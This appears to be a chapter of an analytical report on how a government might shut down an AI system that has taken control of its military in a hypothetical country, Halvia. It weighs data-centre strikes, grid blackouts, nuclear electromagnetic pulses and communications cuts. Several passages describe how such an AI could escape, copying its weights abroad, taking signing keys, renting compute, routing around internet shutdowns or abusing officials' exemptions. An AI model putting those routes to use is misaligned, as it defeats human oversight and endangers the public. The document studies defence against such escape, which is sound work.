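Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. The paper is about rivalry between states. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they argue that if one country tries to gain a monopoly on power by building it, its rivals will sabotage the project. Every government knows this, or will soon, so each has a reason to hold back. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

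The sabotage they describe escalates from espionage to covert interference, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and then wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, but the possibility of them supports the rest of the argument, because a state that could protect its data centres against everything would have less to fear from its rivals.

The paper claims that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. It mentions this only in passing and gives no evidence. A state could bury its data centre instead, but the paper estimates that construction would take three to five times as long as usual, adding several years, and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling a huge underground computer would be difficult, and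 adding ten times as many chips later would be close to impossible. Rivals could also interfere during the long construction, and a buried site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

The UAE may be willing to pay part of that price. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, after the Iranian strikes, the UAE began revising its plans for a major AI data-centre project and considered spreading out the facilities and either building them underground or making them blast-resistant. A partly buried site with fewer chips would cost less than the extreme case that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

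The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the standoff exists by default. Each state would have to believe that its rivals take superintelligence seriously and would attack over it. He points out that North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. States may also fail to notice a dangerous project, especially once developers hide their work or accept some inefficiency to spread it over more sites.

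He also doubts that a missile attack on many of a rival's data centres could stay limited, because it would probably start a full-scale war, possibly a nuclear one. Developers keep backups, and he sees no obvious way for a limited attack to stop a large training run for good. He isn't sure that sabotage would delay a project even by months, or that a few months would be worth much.

### When the machines hold the air defences

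Most of these objections are weaker in Halvia. Its government is trying to stop machines that have already turned against it, so it doesn't need anyone to believe a threat. The sites are on its own soil, and it has records of most of them. No rival state has to decide whether to retaliate, although the machines might retaliate. A short delay is also much more useful, because three days without ground robots could let Halvia's human units retake the checkpoints and the data centres, whereas even three months may change little in a race to build superintelligence.

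If nobody can intercept hypersonic missiles, as claimed, then an AI system with the same interceptors probably can't either, though it might use them better than a human crew. But few countries own such missiles, and Halvia's remaining human units, which have older equipment, would probably need an ally that has them. Even if Halvia owned some, people might not be able to launch them without the software that had just stopped obeying.

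The Gulf strikes show that much cheaper weapons can also reach a data centre. Those sites had the usual fences and guards, which, according to FOX LA, keep out intruders but don't stop missiles. The UAE and Bahrain had air defences, but these also had to protect airports, oil facilities and bases across each country. Concentrating data centres in three or four buildings makes them easier to attack, but a defecting force that expected an attack could also gather its air defences around them.

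The effect of destroying one data centre on air defences would depend on where the air-defence software runs. If it runs in the same data centres as the robots' software, losing the first site may also disable part of the defences. If each air-defence battery has its own computer, the defences keep working, and people attacking the next site face them at full strength. A defence ministry decides this when it buys the equipment, probably with a foreign air force in mind.

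Hendrycks and colleagues advise building large AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack on them would not endanger city populations. This would protect civilians in Halvia too, but after a defection, most of the people who could walk in and switch the data centres off would be far away.

### Copies elsewhere

Destroying a data centre destroys its chips but not necessarily the model that ran on them. A model consists of files, mainly a long list of numbers called its weights, and it can run again anywhere that has those files and enough suitable chips. Amazon's customers saved their services in much the same way.

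For this reason, Barnett and colleagues are optimistic only about shutting down systems that run solely in data centres. Once a system has spread widely over personal computers, they expect shutdown to be much more difficult and consider it unclear whether it is technically feasible. Someone would first have to find the copies, which they think could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". The last resorts they list for further research, such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid, would affect everyone in the area. They give these judgements in a short appendix and report no tests.

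Like the hidden copies Gruetzemacher imagines, however, a model spread across personal computers would be too slow to command an army. It wouldn't fit in one home computer's memory, and if someone split it across many, the parts would have to exchange data over home internet connections for every word or movement the model produced.

Another data centre would be a much better refuge. Scher and Thiergart expect that improved methods will let many data centres train a model together, and they warn that secret sites may be hard to detect. They prefer tracking the chips, starting from the few factories that make them. Running an army is easier to spread across data centres than training a model, because each copy can direct its own group of robots and needs to exchange little with the others. Most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to the leading AI companies, according to Epoch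 AI, so a system with money or a human accomplice could look for space among thousands of ordinary customers.

A copy abroad would still need to reach Halvia's robots and get them to accept its orders. Military machines normally check that a command comes from an authorised sender. If the secret keys used in this check are stored in hardware that never leaves Halvia's data centres, destroying that hardware leaves the foreign copy unable to command the robots. But if the system can copy the keys along with the model, the copy abroad may take over as soon as it finds a link to the robots.

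Operating independently for months is harder for an escaped system than copying itself. It would have to run its own computers, keep its copies working together, get money and more computing power, fix its own faults and avoid the people trying to shut it down. An early system would probably fail at one of these tasks. A simple extrapolation from tests of coding and hacking suggests that systems could become able to run such operations for weeks or months around 2028 to 2030. This assumes that progress continues at its recent pace and that the tests resemble the real work, neither of which is certain.

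The necessary skills are also spreading outside the guarded data centres. An October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the best open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Such models would still be available after a company's data centre was destroyed. They would be separate from the software that defected in Halvia, but that software could use them as tools.

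Governments can make copying harder before anything goes wrong. Barnett and colleagues list better security for model weights, which they think would take significant effort. They also list models that run only on particular hardware, but say no working prototype exists. Such a hardware lock would make a stolen copy useless on rented chips abroad, but it would not affect Halvia's self-contained drones.

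## Shutting down electricity across a region

A government that can't find every data centre, or can't get past the robots guarding them, could shut off electricity to a whole region. The blackout would affect the data centres, the robots' chargers and the repair workshops at once, without anyone having to locate each building, but it would also affect everyone who lives there.

People could black out the region by switching off or destroying parts of the grid, or by detonating a nuclear weapon high above the region. The blackout would help only if the AI forces ran out of power before people lost the means to survive and fight.

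### Stored energy on each side

Grid operators can black out a region without damaging equipment. They disconnect lines and shut down power stations, then restart and reconnect them later. After an accidental failure blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, engineers restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning. Restarting a grid takes hours because many power stations need outside electricity to start, and engineers have to keep supply and demand balanced as they reconnect each area.

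Halvia's government would prefer this kind of blackout to a destructive one, but it would need people who can work the switches. If AI software runs the control rooms and has also stopped obeying, crews would have to travel to individual sites and disconnect equipment by hand, perhaps with drones overhead.

Homes lose power as soon as the grid is off. Hospitals, phone companies and waterworks commonly have generators or batteries, but usually only enough for hours or days. Halvia's machines could draw on military fuel depots. By the earlier estimate, the computers that steer 100,000 ground robots need about 85 MW, not counting cooling. A diesel generator produces roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from a litre of fuel, so these data centres would burn

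$$\frac{85{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 24\ \text{h}}{3.5\ \text{kWh per litre}} \approx 580{,}000\ \text{litres a day},$$

which is about 19 large tanker trucks. The self-contained drones need far less. Suppose Halvia has 10,000 small ones, and each takes half a kilowatt-hour per charge and recharges four times a day. Together they need

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 4 \times 0.5\ \text{kWh}}{3.5\ \text{kWh per litre}} \approx 5{,}700\ \text{litres a day}.$$

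A depot with a million litres of diesel would run the data centres for less than two days, or the drones for almost six months. A blackout could therefore stop the ground robots within days if people also kept the fuel trucks away, but the drones would still be operating after nearly every hospital generator in the country had stopped. Halvia's crewed units also burn diesel, as do ambulances and food trucks, so both sides would fight over the same depots.

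A partial blackout might not affect the machines. If Halvia normally uses 5,000 MW, the data centres account for less than 2 percent of it. A blackout that removed 95 percent of the supply would leave 250 MW, almost three times what they need. The result then depends on who controls the switches that direct the remaining electricity. Human operators could keep a hospital on and a base off, while machines in control of the switches could power the base and cut off the hospital.

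### Grid attacks in earlier wars

Several air forces have tried to weaken an enemy by destroying its electricity supply. Thomas Griffith, a US Air Force officer, compared the American attempts in *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994). He found that such attacks usually failed to achieve their strategic aims, even when they destroyed almost all of a country's generating capacity.

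In June 1952, American aircraft knocked out 90 percent of North Korea's power in four days and blacked out the whole country for two weeks. The North Korean army kept fighting, largely because its supplies came from the Soviet Union and China. In 1967, bombing destroyed 85 percent of North Vietnam's generating capacity. The government used about 2,000 portable generators and five underground diesel stations to keep power going to its most important users. The United States bombed the grid again in 1972, and Griffith found that the loss of power hardly affected military facilities or political leaders.

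American planners attacked both grids mainly to coerce the enemy's leaders by making the war more damaging to them. In Iraq in 1991, they mainly wanted to disable military equipment and command centres, so Iraq is the better test of denial.

Before the war, Iraq had 9,500 MW of generating capacity and needed only slightly more than half at peak times. The American-led coalition cut this capacity to less than 300 MW, using about 1 percent of all US sorties. The planners expected the Iraqi government and army to have backup generators, and the coalition also attacked Iraq's fuel production and storage, partly so that the generators would run out of fuel.

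Forcing an army onto generators does have some effect. The historian Richard Davis writes, in a passage reproduced by the Danish Peace Academy, that the loss of power hampered the Iraqi government's daily work and disrupted the country's air-defence network, because unsteady current from generators can upset sensitive electronics. The US Department of Defense also judged that losing the main power supply in the first days of the war reduced Iraq's ability to respond to attacks.

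Griffith saw the effects himself as a prisoner of war in Baghdad. Most of the places where his captors held or questioned him had no electricity. But the underground military intelligence headquarters had light, heating, ventilation and a working kitchen on every visit over two weeks, and at an intelligence service prison, guards took him to his cell in a lift. His observations cover only a few buildings, though they fit his more general finding that Iraq may have suffered temporary confusion but no paralysis.

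Repairs were slow. A senior Iraqi engineer told Reuters in February 1991 that Baghdad would need at least a year to recover its full power supply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Baghdad May Not Have Full Power for a Year*. Four months after the war, Iraq was generating 20 to 25 percent of its pre-war capacity, according to a Harvard study cited by the blog Musings on Iraq (2016). The Center for Economic and Social Rights' *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991) found that the country desperately needed spare parts for power stations, waterworks and sewage plants. An army that could take what it wanted first would have had plenty of power even at 20 percent of the old capacity, about 1,900 MW, while hospitals and waterworks competed for the rest.

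NATO's attacks on Serbia in 1999 show how much the speed of repair depends on the kind of damage. At first, NATO used bombs that short-circuited electrical equipment without wrecking it. Serbian crews took about 15 hours to undo the first attack and about four hours for each later one, according to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2000). NATO then turned to high explosives, whose damage could take weeks to repair.

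By the end of the campaign, NATO had destroyed 35 percent of Serbia's electric power capacity and at times had cut power to as much as 80 percent of the country, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force*. The second figure is higher because a working power station can't supply customers whose connection to it is broken.

Allied officials said they wanted to disrupt the Yugoslav army in Kosovo, but the effects on civilians are easier to document. *How NATO blacks out Belgrade* (Varadarajan, 1999) reported hospitals running on generators, disrupted water supplies and public transport at a standstill. NATO pilots saw nearly 700 surface-to-air missile launches over the whole campaign, so Serbia's air defences could evidently fire without a dependable grid for at least part of it.

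Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, eventually accepted NATO's terms. RAND's *The Conflict over Kosovo* examines why, with particular attention to the pressure that bombing put on the population and leadership. That kind of pressure works only on a leader who minds losing electricity or fears the people who have lost it, and defecting machines might do neither.

Russia has attacked Ukraine's grid for much longer, from October 2022 into 2026. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in June 2024 that Russian strikes had destroyed 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, equal to half the previous winter's peak demand. Ukrainian crews often reconnected customers within hours or days, but rebuilding a wrecked power station takes much longer. Ukraine rationed electricity, imported some from its European neighbours and bought or received large numbers of generators.

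The Ukrainian army kept fighting through these blackouts. Its crews charge their small battery-powered drones, the closest existing counterpart to Halvia's, from generators and vehicles near the front. The Belarusian news site Zerkalo, which discussed Griffith's thesis alongside the Russian strikes of late 2022, quotes a Russian statement that Ukraine could end its population's suffering by meeting Russia's demands. Russia evidently hoped to coerce Ukraine as well as damage its military, but Ukraine did not give in.

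### What those wars suggest about AI forces

None of these armies collapsed because it lost the grid, but all of them consisted mainly of people. Unlike a robot, an infantryman in a trench can fight for weeks without electricity. The data centres that steer Halvia's ground robots also need much more power than the radios and radars of an ordinary army. A blackout should therefore hurt Halvia's ground robots more than it hurt the Iraqi army.

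Outside help matters too. North Korea and North Vietnam could keep fighting after losing most of their industry because the Soviet Union and China replaced what it had made. Ukraine has help from its European neighbours. Halvia's machines would probably have no such help, so their position would be closer to that of Iraq, which was under an embargo. But Iraq's government still found enough fuel for its priority buildings during a six-week air campaign.

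The largest difference may be the repair crews' loyalties. Engineers in Serbia and Ukraine worked to restore power as fast as they could because they were on the same side as the people who needed it, whereas engineers in Halvia would want the military sites to stay without power. But if the machines can make the repairs or force engineers to make them, outages could get shorter with practice, as in Serbia, where crews cut their repair time from 15 hours to four.

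Griffith also complains that air planners repeatedly assumed the enemy would do nothing in response. Every government in his study rationed power, changed working hours or found substitutes, sometimes ones nobody had predicted. An AI system that controls the grid could probably ration power faster than any ministry. It might disconnect whole cities within minutes to keep a few bases running, regardless of how the residents would react.

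The layout of the grid limits what a shutdown can achieve. In some countries a few large plants supply most of the electricity, while in China, by Griffith's count, losing the 100 biggest would have removed only a quarter. Since he wrote, rooftop solar panels and large batteries have spread generation and storage much more widely. They would help Halvia's households through a blackout, but its drones could charge from them too.

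### How a nuclear explosion can black out a region

The other way to black out a region is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), produced by a nuclear weapon that explodes too high for its blast and heat to do much on the ground. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Joshua Keating's Vox article about Vermeer's paper, cites the 1962 Starfish Prime test as the precedent. The United States exploded a nuclear weapon high above the Pacific, and some streetlights went out in Hawaii, well over 1,000 kilometres away.

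The early part of the pulse, E1, lasts about a millionth of a second. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons loose from air molecules high in the atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off a very strong burst of radio energy. Any metal below can act as an antenna and carry a voltage into the electronics connected to it.

The middle part, E2, resembles the effects of lightning. The late part, E3, lasts from seconds to minutes. The explosion disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and the slowly changing field drives currents through long power lines, much as a solar storm does. Those currents can overheat large transformers or make the grid unstable.

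The early pulse could damage a drone. The late pulse would do little damage to one because drones have no long wires, but it could damage a national grid, which has thousands of kilometres of them. Vermeer therefore treats the early pulse as the weapon and the late pulse mainly as a source of massive collateral damage, though he adds that future work could consider using the late pulse to cut off an AI's electricity.

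He thinks HEMP would be a viable option only if four assumptions held:

1. The pulse damages or disrupts enough of the electronics on the ground.
2. Enough suitable nuclear weapons are available, along with missiles or other vehicles to deliver them.
3. The pulse does more harm to the AI's pursuit of its goals than to people's efforts to survive.
4. Other nuclear powers don't respond with a massive attack of their own.

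Vermeer says it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the pulse had to cover the world.

### The dispute over how much damage it would do

The usual benchmark for the strongest early pulse is an electric field of 50,000 volts per metre. The voltage in a short wire is roughly the field multiplied by the wire's length, so a wire one centimetre long picks up

$$50{,}000\ \text{V/m} \times 0.01\ \text{m} = 500\ \text{V}.$$

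If an electromagnetic pulse induces 500 volts in an unshielded wire, that could destroy a small electronic component. A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 decibels of shielding, which reduces the field inside to a tenth of the field outside, so the same wire would pick up 50 volts. Concrete and masonry shield less, though still significantly. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which helps against the pulse.

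Large data centres are often windowless, and their outer walls may contain a lot of metal. Vermeer suspects that the buildings a government would most want to hit are especially well shielded. A pulse's effect on each device also depends on which way the device faces, what it connects to and whether it is switched on. He sees no practical way to determine the effect without setting off a real pulse.

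American experts disagree about what would happen to the grid. In *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse and the Bulk Power System* (2019), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies fund, concluded that one explosion could black out several states but not the whole country. EPRI expected the pulse to destroy few large transformers, and thought recovery could take about as long as after other large blackouts if companies had already protected their electronics against the early pulse.

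The EMP Commission, a panel of experts that Congress set up in 2001, was far more pessimistic. It warned in 2004 that a pulse could be catastrophic for American society, and in a longer 2008 report that recovery could take months or years. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, so a country that lost many of them at once would wait a long time for replacements.

EPRI and the Commission disagree partly because they studied different things. EPRI modelled the high-voltage network and mostly left out power stations, local lines and the other services a grid needs. The Commission looked at electricity, telecommunications, fuel, water and transport together. Repair crews need phones and diesel, and phone companies and fuel pumps need electricity, so damage that looks manageable in one system can last much longer when all of them fail at once.

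EPRI and the Commission also imagined different attacks. EPRI's main scenarios involved a single explosion. The Commission wanted the country to be ready for a capable enemy that chose the most damaging attack it could, and it later recommended planning for a late pulse much stronger than the one in EPRI's main scenario. Their institutional positions may also have mattered, since electricity companies would have to pay for much of the shielding, while Congress had asked the Commission to assess a threat.

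Some military writers share the Commission's concern. *Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2.0* (Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio, 2019) draws on exercises with more than 220 specialists in spring 2019. It stresses that the armed forces and civilian society depend on the same infrastructure, so harm to one will reach the other. But it too acknowledges that there is little consensus on how much damage would occur.

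If EPRI is right, the power may return before the drones have used up their fuel. If the Commission is right, the blackout could last long enough for the machines to exhaust even a large fuel depot, but people would have to survive those months without electricity. A pulse would therefore appeal to a government only if it ruined the machines' electronics and mostly spared the grid, which nobody can guarantee.

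### How many explosions it would take

Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce more than 75 percent of the peak field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The pulse would cover more than a million square kilometres in total, but most of that area would receive less than half the peak. Exploding the weapon higher spreads the pulse further and weakens it. A larger weapon does not help much, because the peak field stops increasing once the explosive power passes a certain level.

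The number of explosions needed to cover an area $A$ with a strong pulse is therefore at least

$$N = \frac{A}{100{,}000\ \text{km}^2}.$$

The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, which gives 80. Vermeer's own range is 50 to 100, because the estimate is rough. For the world, he supposes that a government needs to hit only a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land:

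$$\frac{0.1 \times 150{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 150\ \text{explosions}.$$

The areas would also have to overlap to leave no gaps, which raises the number of explosions needed. A government that accepted a weaker pulse would need fewer explosions but would be less sure of damaging anything.

The United States has several thousand nuclear warheads, so using 150 is possible. It would be harder to have enough suitable warheads on vehicles that can deliver them to the right places. Vermeer assumes this would be feasible for a limited set of small areas, such as all of one country's data centres, but finds a worldwide pulse much more doubtful.

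The explosions couldn't all happen at once either. Each one strips electrons from air molecules in the upper atmosphere, and the air has to recover before another explosion nearby can produce a full pulse. Nobody knows how long that takes. An AI system that survived the first explosion could use that time to move its robots under cover or copy itself to a region that hadn't been hit yet.

Shutting down Halvia's electricity would take far fewer weapons. If Halvia covers 200,000 square kilometres, two explosions might be enough, ignoring overlap. But each pulse reaches more than a million square kilometres, so at least 800,000 square kilometres of the affected area would lie outside Halvia's borders. The pulse would be weaker in neighbouring countries, but it might still drive enough current through their long power lines to cause blackouts. Those countries would also be best placed to send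 Halvia fuel, engineers and troops.

### Robots that survive the pulse

Armed forces have long prepared some of their equipment for a nuclear war. In 1999, the US Department of Defense issued a standard for shielding critical command facilities against the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Civilian equipment, such as telephones and ambulances, is rarely shielded. A pulse over Halvia could therefore leave the drones working and disable much of what people would use against them.

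Suppose Halvia's defence ministry shielded its drones because it feared a foreign HEMP attack, and some are also inside metal hangars when the pulse arrives. The drones keep flying, but the ground robots stop for as long as their data centres or links are down. That might be minutes if the computers only need restarting, or much longer if the pulse has damaged them. Mobile phones lose their network, water pumps stop and the crewed units lose contact with the government.

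Simple arithmetic shows how this could make the government's position worse. Let $R$ be the number of working drones for each working crewed vehicle before the pulse. If the pulse disables a fraction $a$ of the drones and a fraction $h$ of the crewed vehicles, the ratio becomes

$$R' = R \times \frac{1-a}{1-h}.$$

Suppose Halvia has 10,000 drones, ten for each vehicle, and the pulse disables 20 percent of the drones and 60 percent of the vehicles. The ratio of drones to vehicles rises from 10 to 20, even though 2,000 drones no longer work. If the pulse instead disabled 60 percent of the drones and 20 percent of the vehicles, the ratio would fall to 5.

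The percentages depend on equipment that engineers can examine in peacetime. Halvia's crewed vehicles are a generation or two old, and vehicles with few electronics should have less for the pulse to damage. Their radios, and the generators that charge the radios, may be more fragile. Shielding the radios and generators would be useful even if the government never considered using HEMP, because a foreign enemy or the defecting machines might cause a pulse.

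Shielding would not protect Halvia's civilians from losing electricity. An AI with backups abroad and shielded drones could recover in both of the ways Vermeer warns about.

### The risk that it looks like a nuclear first strike

A country that detects nuclear missiles being launched has little time to learn their purpose. In its first minutes, a missile meant to explode above a continent could look the same as one meant to destroy a city. Vermeer warns that unless other governments had received a credible explanation, a HEMP attack on computers abroad would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Nuclear-armed adversaries and even partners might respond in kind.

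An explanation sent in advance may not be enough. In January 1995, Russian warning crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks before, but the message had not reached the crews. After a defection, a foreign government would also have to wonder who had sent the explanation, because machines that controlled a country's missiles could claim that their launch was a human attempt to stop a rogue AI.

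Stuckenberg and colleagues appear to contradict Vermeer on this point. They conclude that electromagnetic and cyber attacks offer a way to harm a large part of a modern nation "without a retaliatory attack". But the electromagnetic attacks they discuss include non-nuclear ones that a country might struggle to trace or might not regard as war. A country would notice even one nuclear explosion in space, let alone 150.

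If a government explodes one weapon above its own territory, the danger is smaller because it is not attacking anyone else's cities or forces, but some danger remains. Neighbours could lose power, and radiation from the explosion could damage other countries' satellites, as Starfish Prime damaged several in 1962. If the damaged satellites included some that warn of missile launches, a nuclear power might lose part of its warning system just when it most wanted to know whether more missiles were coming.

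## Cutting communications

Cutting communications would do less lasting damage than blacking out a region. Homes, hospitals and waterworks would keep their electricity, and engineers can often reconnect a network within hours. In Halvia, a cut could also stop the ground robots without anyone reaching their data centres. But people would lose many of their own links when they most needed to organise.

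### Copying, coordination and control

A government could cut communications to stop an AI system from copying itself to other computers, to stop the machines from coordinating, or to stop remotely run machines from receiving decisions. These aims require different cuts because they involve very different amounts of data.

Copying involves large files. Sending $D$ bits over a link that carries $r$ bits per second takes

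$$t = \frac{D}{r}\ \text{seconds}.$$

Suppose the model that runs Halvia's forces fills one terabyte, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. A fibre line carrying 10 gigabits per second could copy it elsewhere in about 13 minutes. A satellite link carrying 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours, and a military radio carrying 10 kilobits per second would take about 25 years. Leaving the machines with only slow radio links would therefore prevent copying almost as well as cutting every link, but only if people did it before the copying finished. It also wouldn't stop a human accomplice from carrying a disk across the border.

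Coordination needs very little data. An order to gather at a bridge might take 1,000 bits, which a slow radio sending 10,000 bits per second could transmit in a tenth of a second. To stop the machines from coordinating, people would have to cut nearly every link, however slow.

Remote control needs a fast link that works all the time. If each of Halvia's 100,000 ground robots sends two megabits of video per second to its data centre, the force needs 200 gigabits per second. A surviving link of one gigabit per second could serve only 500 robots. With lower-quality video, the AI could perhaps control several times as many, but most of the force would still stop. Even a few minutes' interruption could help soldiers get past a checkpoint, though it would barely delay a copy.

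| What people cut | Copying | Coordination | Remote control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet links to other countries | Slows or stops copying abroad | Little effect inside the country | No effect if the data centres are inside the country |
| Routing or naming on the public internet | Slows it, unless the AI finds a way around | Hampers units that use the public internet | Little effect on robots with military links |
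| Military fibre lines | Stops copying over those lines | Hampers it between bases | Stops robots that have no other link |
| Radio links, by jamming | Little effect, because large files mostly travel by cable | Hampers it near the jammer | Stops radio-controlled robots near the jammer |
| Satellite links | Closes one route abroad | Hampers it over long distances | Stops robots that have no other link |

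### Three layers of the public internet

Vermeer asks whether the United States could shut down the whole internet to stop a hostile AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. He examines three layers: routing between networks, the naming system, and the physical exchange points and cables.

The internet consists of separately run networks, and Vermeer puts their number at about 200,000. Routers direct data between them by exchanging lists of the addresses that each network can reach, and a small group of very large companies carries traffic between the other networks. If all of those companies stopped routing traffic at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of them are probably outside the United States, so the US government could not simply order them to stop. A highly capable AI might also set up its own routes through smaller or private networks that it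 controlled, and Vermeer thinks it may be unrealistic to assume that it couldn't.

The naming system translates the names that people type, such as the address of a news site, into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the other three in allied countries, so he considers this layer perhaps the easiest to shut down. Losing it would have little effect at first because many other computers store recent answers, and most lookups would fail only after about a day. The naming system exists mainly for people's convenience. An AI might not need it, since it could store the numbers and use them directly, so a shutdown would probably disrupt people more than the AI.

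Vermeer concludes that nobody could physically disconnect the entire internet in time to stop a hostile AI. Companies physically connect their networks at exchange points, of which there are more than 1,000 worldwide by some counts and more than 1,500 by others. More than 600 submarine cables were active or planned in early 2025, and such cables reportedly carry over 99 percent of the internet traffic between continents. Even without the exchange points and submarine cables, data could still travel over satellites, cables within each country, and private lines that large companies have built.

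Heavy disruption is still possible, because traffic is so concentrated that losing a small share of the exchange points and cables could disrupt most of it. Some regions might lose their connection altogether. By the arithmetic above, such disruption would seriously hinder copying large models between continents but only slightly hinder sending short messages. Gruetzemacher also thinks a partial shutdown could be useful, though he expects the AI would probably keep spreading.

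Halvia's government only has to isolate one country, which is easier than shutting down the world's internet. Vermeer suggests that even the United States might manage to isolate itself if it controlled its own large network companies. Without cutting any connections, the government could also make it harder for an AI to copy itself. Barnett and colleagues propose strict identity checks at companies that rent out computing power, so that an escaped AI would struggle to find somewhere to run. Other countries would need to have these checks in place before the defection.

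### What governments have switched off

Governments often shut down parts of the internet, usually to control their own populations. *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026), by the digital-rights group Access Now, lists at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries, the highest number on record. The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the surge of internet shutdowns in 2025* reports that only 28 countries had shutdowns in 2016, and that 75 of the 2025 shutdowns continued into 2026. These totals include blocks on individual platforms, so they overstate how often whole countries go offline. Tanzania had a more complete shutdown, a five-day blackout during the October 2025 elections, according to Access Now.

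Iran's government has gone much further, cutting off the internet for 18 days in January 2026, during mass protests, and again on 28 February, after the American and Israeli attack. The second shutdown cut off more than 99 percent of the country, according to The National's *Iranians reach 120 days without internet as blackout continues* (2026). By its 37th day it was the longest nationwide shutdown the monitoring group NetBlocks had recorded, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran's internet blackout longest nationwide shutdown on record* (2026). It lasted more than 2,093 hours, or about 87 days, by the NetBlocks count in Finance.ua's *В Иране возобновилась работа интернета после трех месяцев блокировки*.

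A government can keep about 90 million people off the global internet for months, as Iran's did. But data still moved inside the country, because the authorities left a domestic network running with access to approved sites. They also exempted some phone cards from the restrictions and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026), quietly kept full access for elites. Some others reached the global internet with smuggled satellite terminals or software that disguises where a connection comes from.

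A shutdown like Iran's could make it harder for Halvia's AI to copy itself abroad, but it would not stop the AI from copying itself to another data centre in Halvia. The exemptions would be a serious gap, because an AI that had been running the army might already have the passwords of exempt officials. Iran's filters only had to stop ordinary citizens. Iran's shutdown also depended on network staff who followed the government's orders and on equipment that still responded to those staff.

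Iran's armed forces kept operating too. Their drones hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE on 1 March, a day after the second shutdown began. A drone flying to a fixed location does not need the public internet, and armies have other ways to communicate.

### Military links

Armed forces have their own radios, satellite connections and fibre lines because they expect an enemy to attack civilian networks. Halvia's ground robots would probably receive their commands by fibre for most of the distance and by radio for the last few kilometres. If the government shut down the public internet, the robots might still receive every command.

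A military fibre line can carry large amounts of data, and nobody can jam it from a distance, so people would have to cut or unplug it or switch off the equipment at one end. Armies also often rent capacity on commercial cables, so civilian engineers may be able to block some military traffic if they can identify it.

If a foreign company runs the satellites Halvia uses, its staff can switch off Halvia's terminals from abroad, out of reach of Halvia's machines. If Halvia runs its own satellites through software that has stopped obeying, there may be no one who can cut the satellite links.

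Radio is easier to disrupt from a distance. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency a machine uses, and the machine loses the signal if the noise is strong enough. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance in open air, so a jammer ten times as far from a robot as the transmitter it receives from needs about 100 times the power to match that transmitter's signal. Jamming therefore works best close to the machines. It may also block the radios of the people doing it.

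### How jamming changed the drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly armies adapt to jamming. Both sides use large numbers of small drones that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera, and both jam the radio links that carry the video and the pilot's commands. One response was to replace the radio link with a thin optical fibre that the drone unwinds behind it as it flies, so there is no radio link to jam.

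Russia first used fiber-optic drones in large numbers in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* reports that the drones attacked the single supply route the Ukrainian troops depended on and helped force their withdrawal in March 2025. Ukraine copied the idea and approved more than 80 designs of its own within months.

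The drones' range has also grown. Fibre-optic drones can now strike at more than 30 kilometres, and one Ukrainian unit has a model that reaches about 40. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says some Russian models have had a range of up to 50 kilometres since late 2025, according to Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym*.

Drones now use enough optical fibre to affect the world market for it. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which relays a Financial Times report, cites an estimate that drones could use 146 million kilometres of fibre in 2026, 155 percent more than in 2025. At 30 kilometres each, that is enough for almost five million drones. The price of good fibre has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre, so the cable for one drone can cost almost $1,000. Because of this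 cost, some manufacturers have gone back to wireless control.

Fibre has other drawbacks. In Novyny.LIVE's *Hunting drones*, Yaroslav Filimonov, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes jamming equipment, says that the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag and the drones are hard to manoeuvre in cities. He concludes that fibre-optic drones did not replace radio-controlled ones in 2025. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the return to wireless control is consistent with what he says.

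Radio links have also become harder to jam. Russian engineers keep changing frequencies and improving the software that protects the signal. Filimonov adds that some of Russia's long-range Shahed drones now pass data along a chain from one drone to the next. Because each drone has a transmitter nearby, jamming it from far away is much harder.

A drone that makes its own decisions needs no communications link. Some drones in Ukraine already carry software that keeps them on course for a target if the pilot's signal fails near the end of the flight. Halvia's self-contained drones are far more autonomous, choosing where to go and what to attack. According to Filimonov, nobody in 2025 was mass-producing drones that find and strike targets without an operator, although testing is under way.

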